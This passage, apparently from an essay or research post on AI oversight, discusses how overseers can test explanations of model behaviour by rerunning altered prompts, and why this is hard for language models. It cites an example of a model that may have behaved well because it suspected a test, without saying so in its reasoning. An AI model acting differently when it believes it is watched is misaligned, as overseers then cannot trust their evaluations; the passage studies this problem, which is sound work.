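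Reruns work well for a loan model, where a test takes seconds and has no consequences. With a language model, the overseer needs many responses to each version of the input, because a single changed answer could be due to chance. An overseer also can't rerun cases that haven't arrived yet, so they need a general idea of how the system behaves to decide which ones to watch.

An explanation would be most valuable, but also hardest to check, when the overseer cannot edit the prompt to change only the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected a test, though it did not write this down. Removing every clue that might have made it suspicious could change much else in the prompt, so the overseer would not know which change had made the difference.
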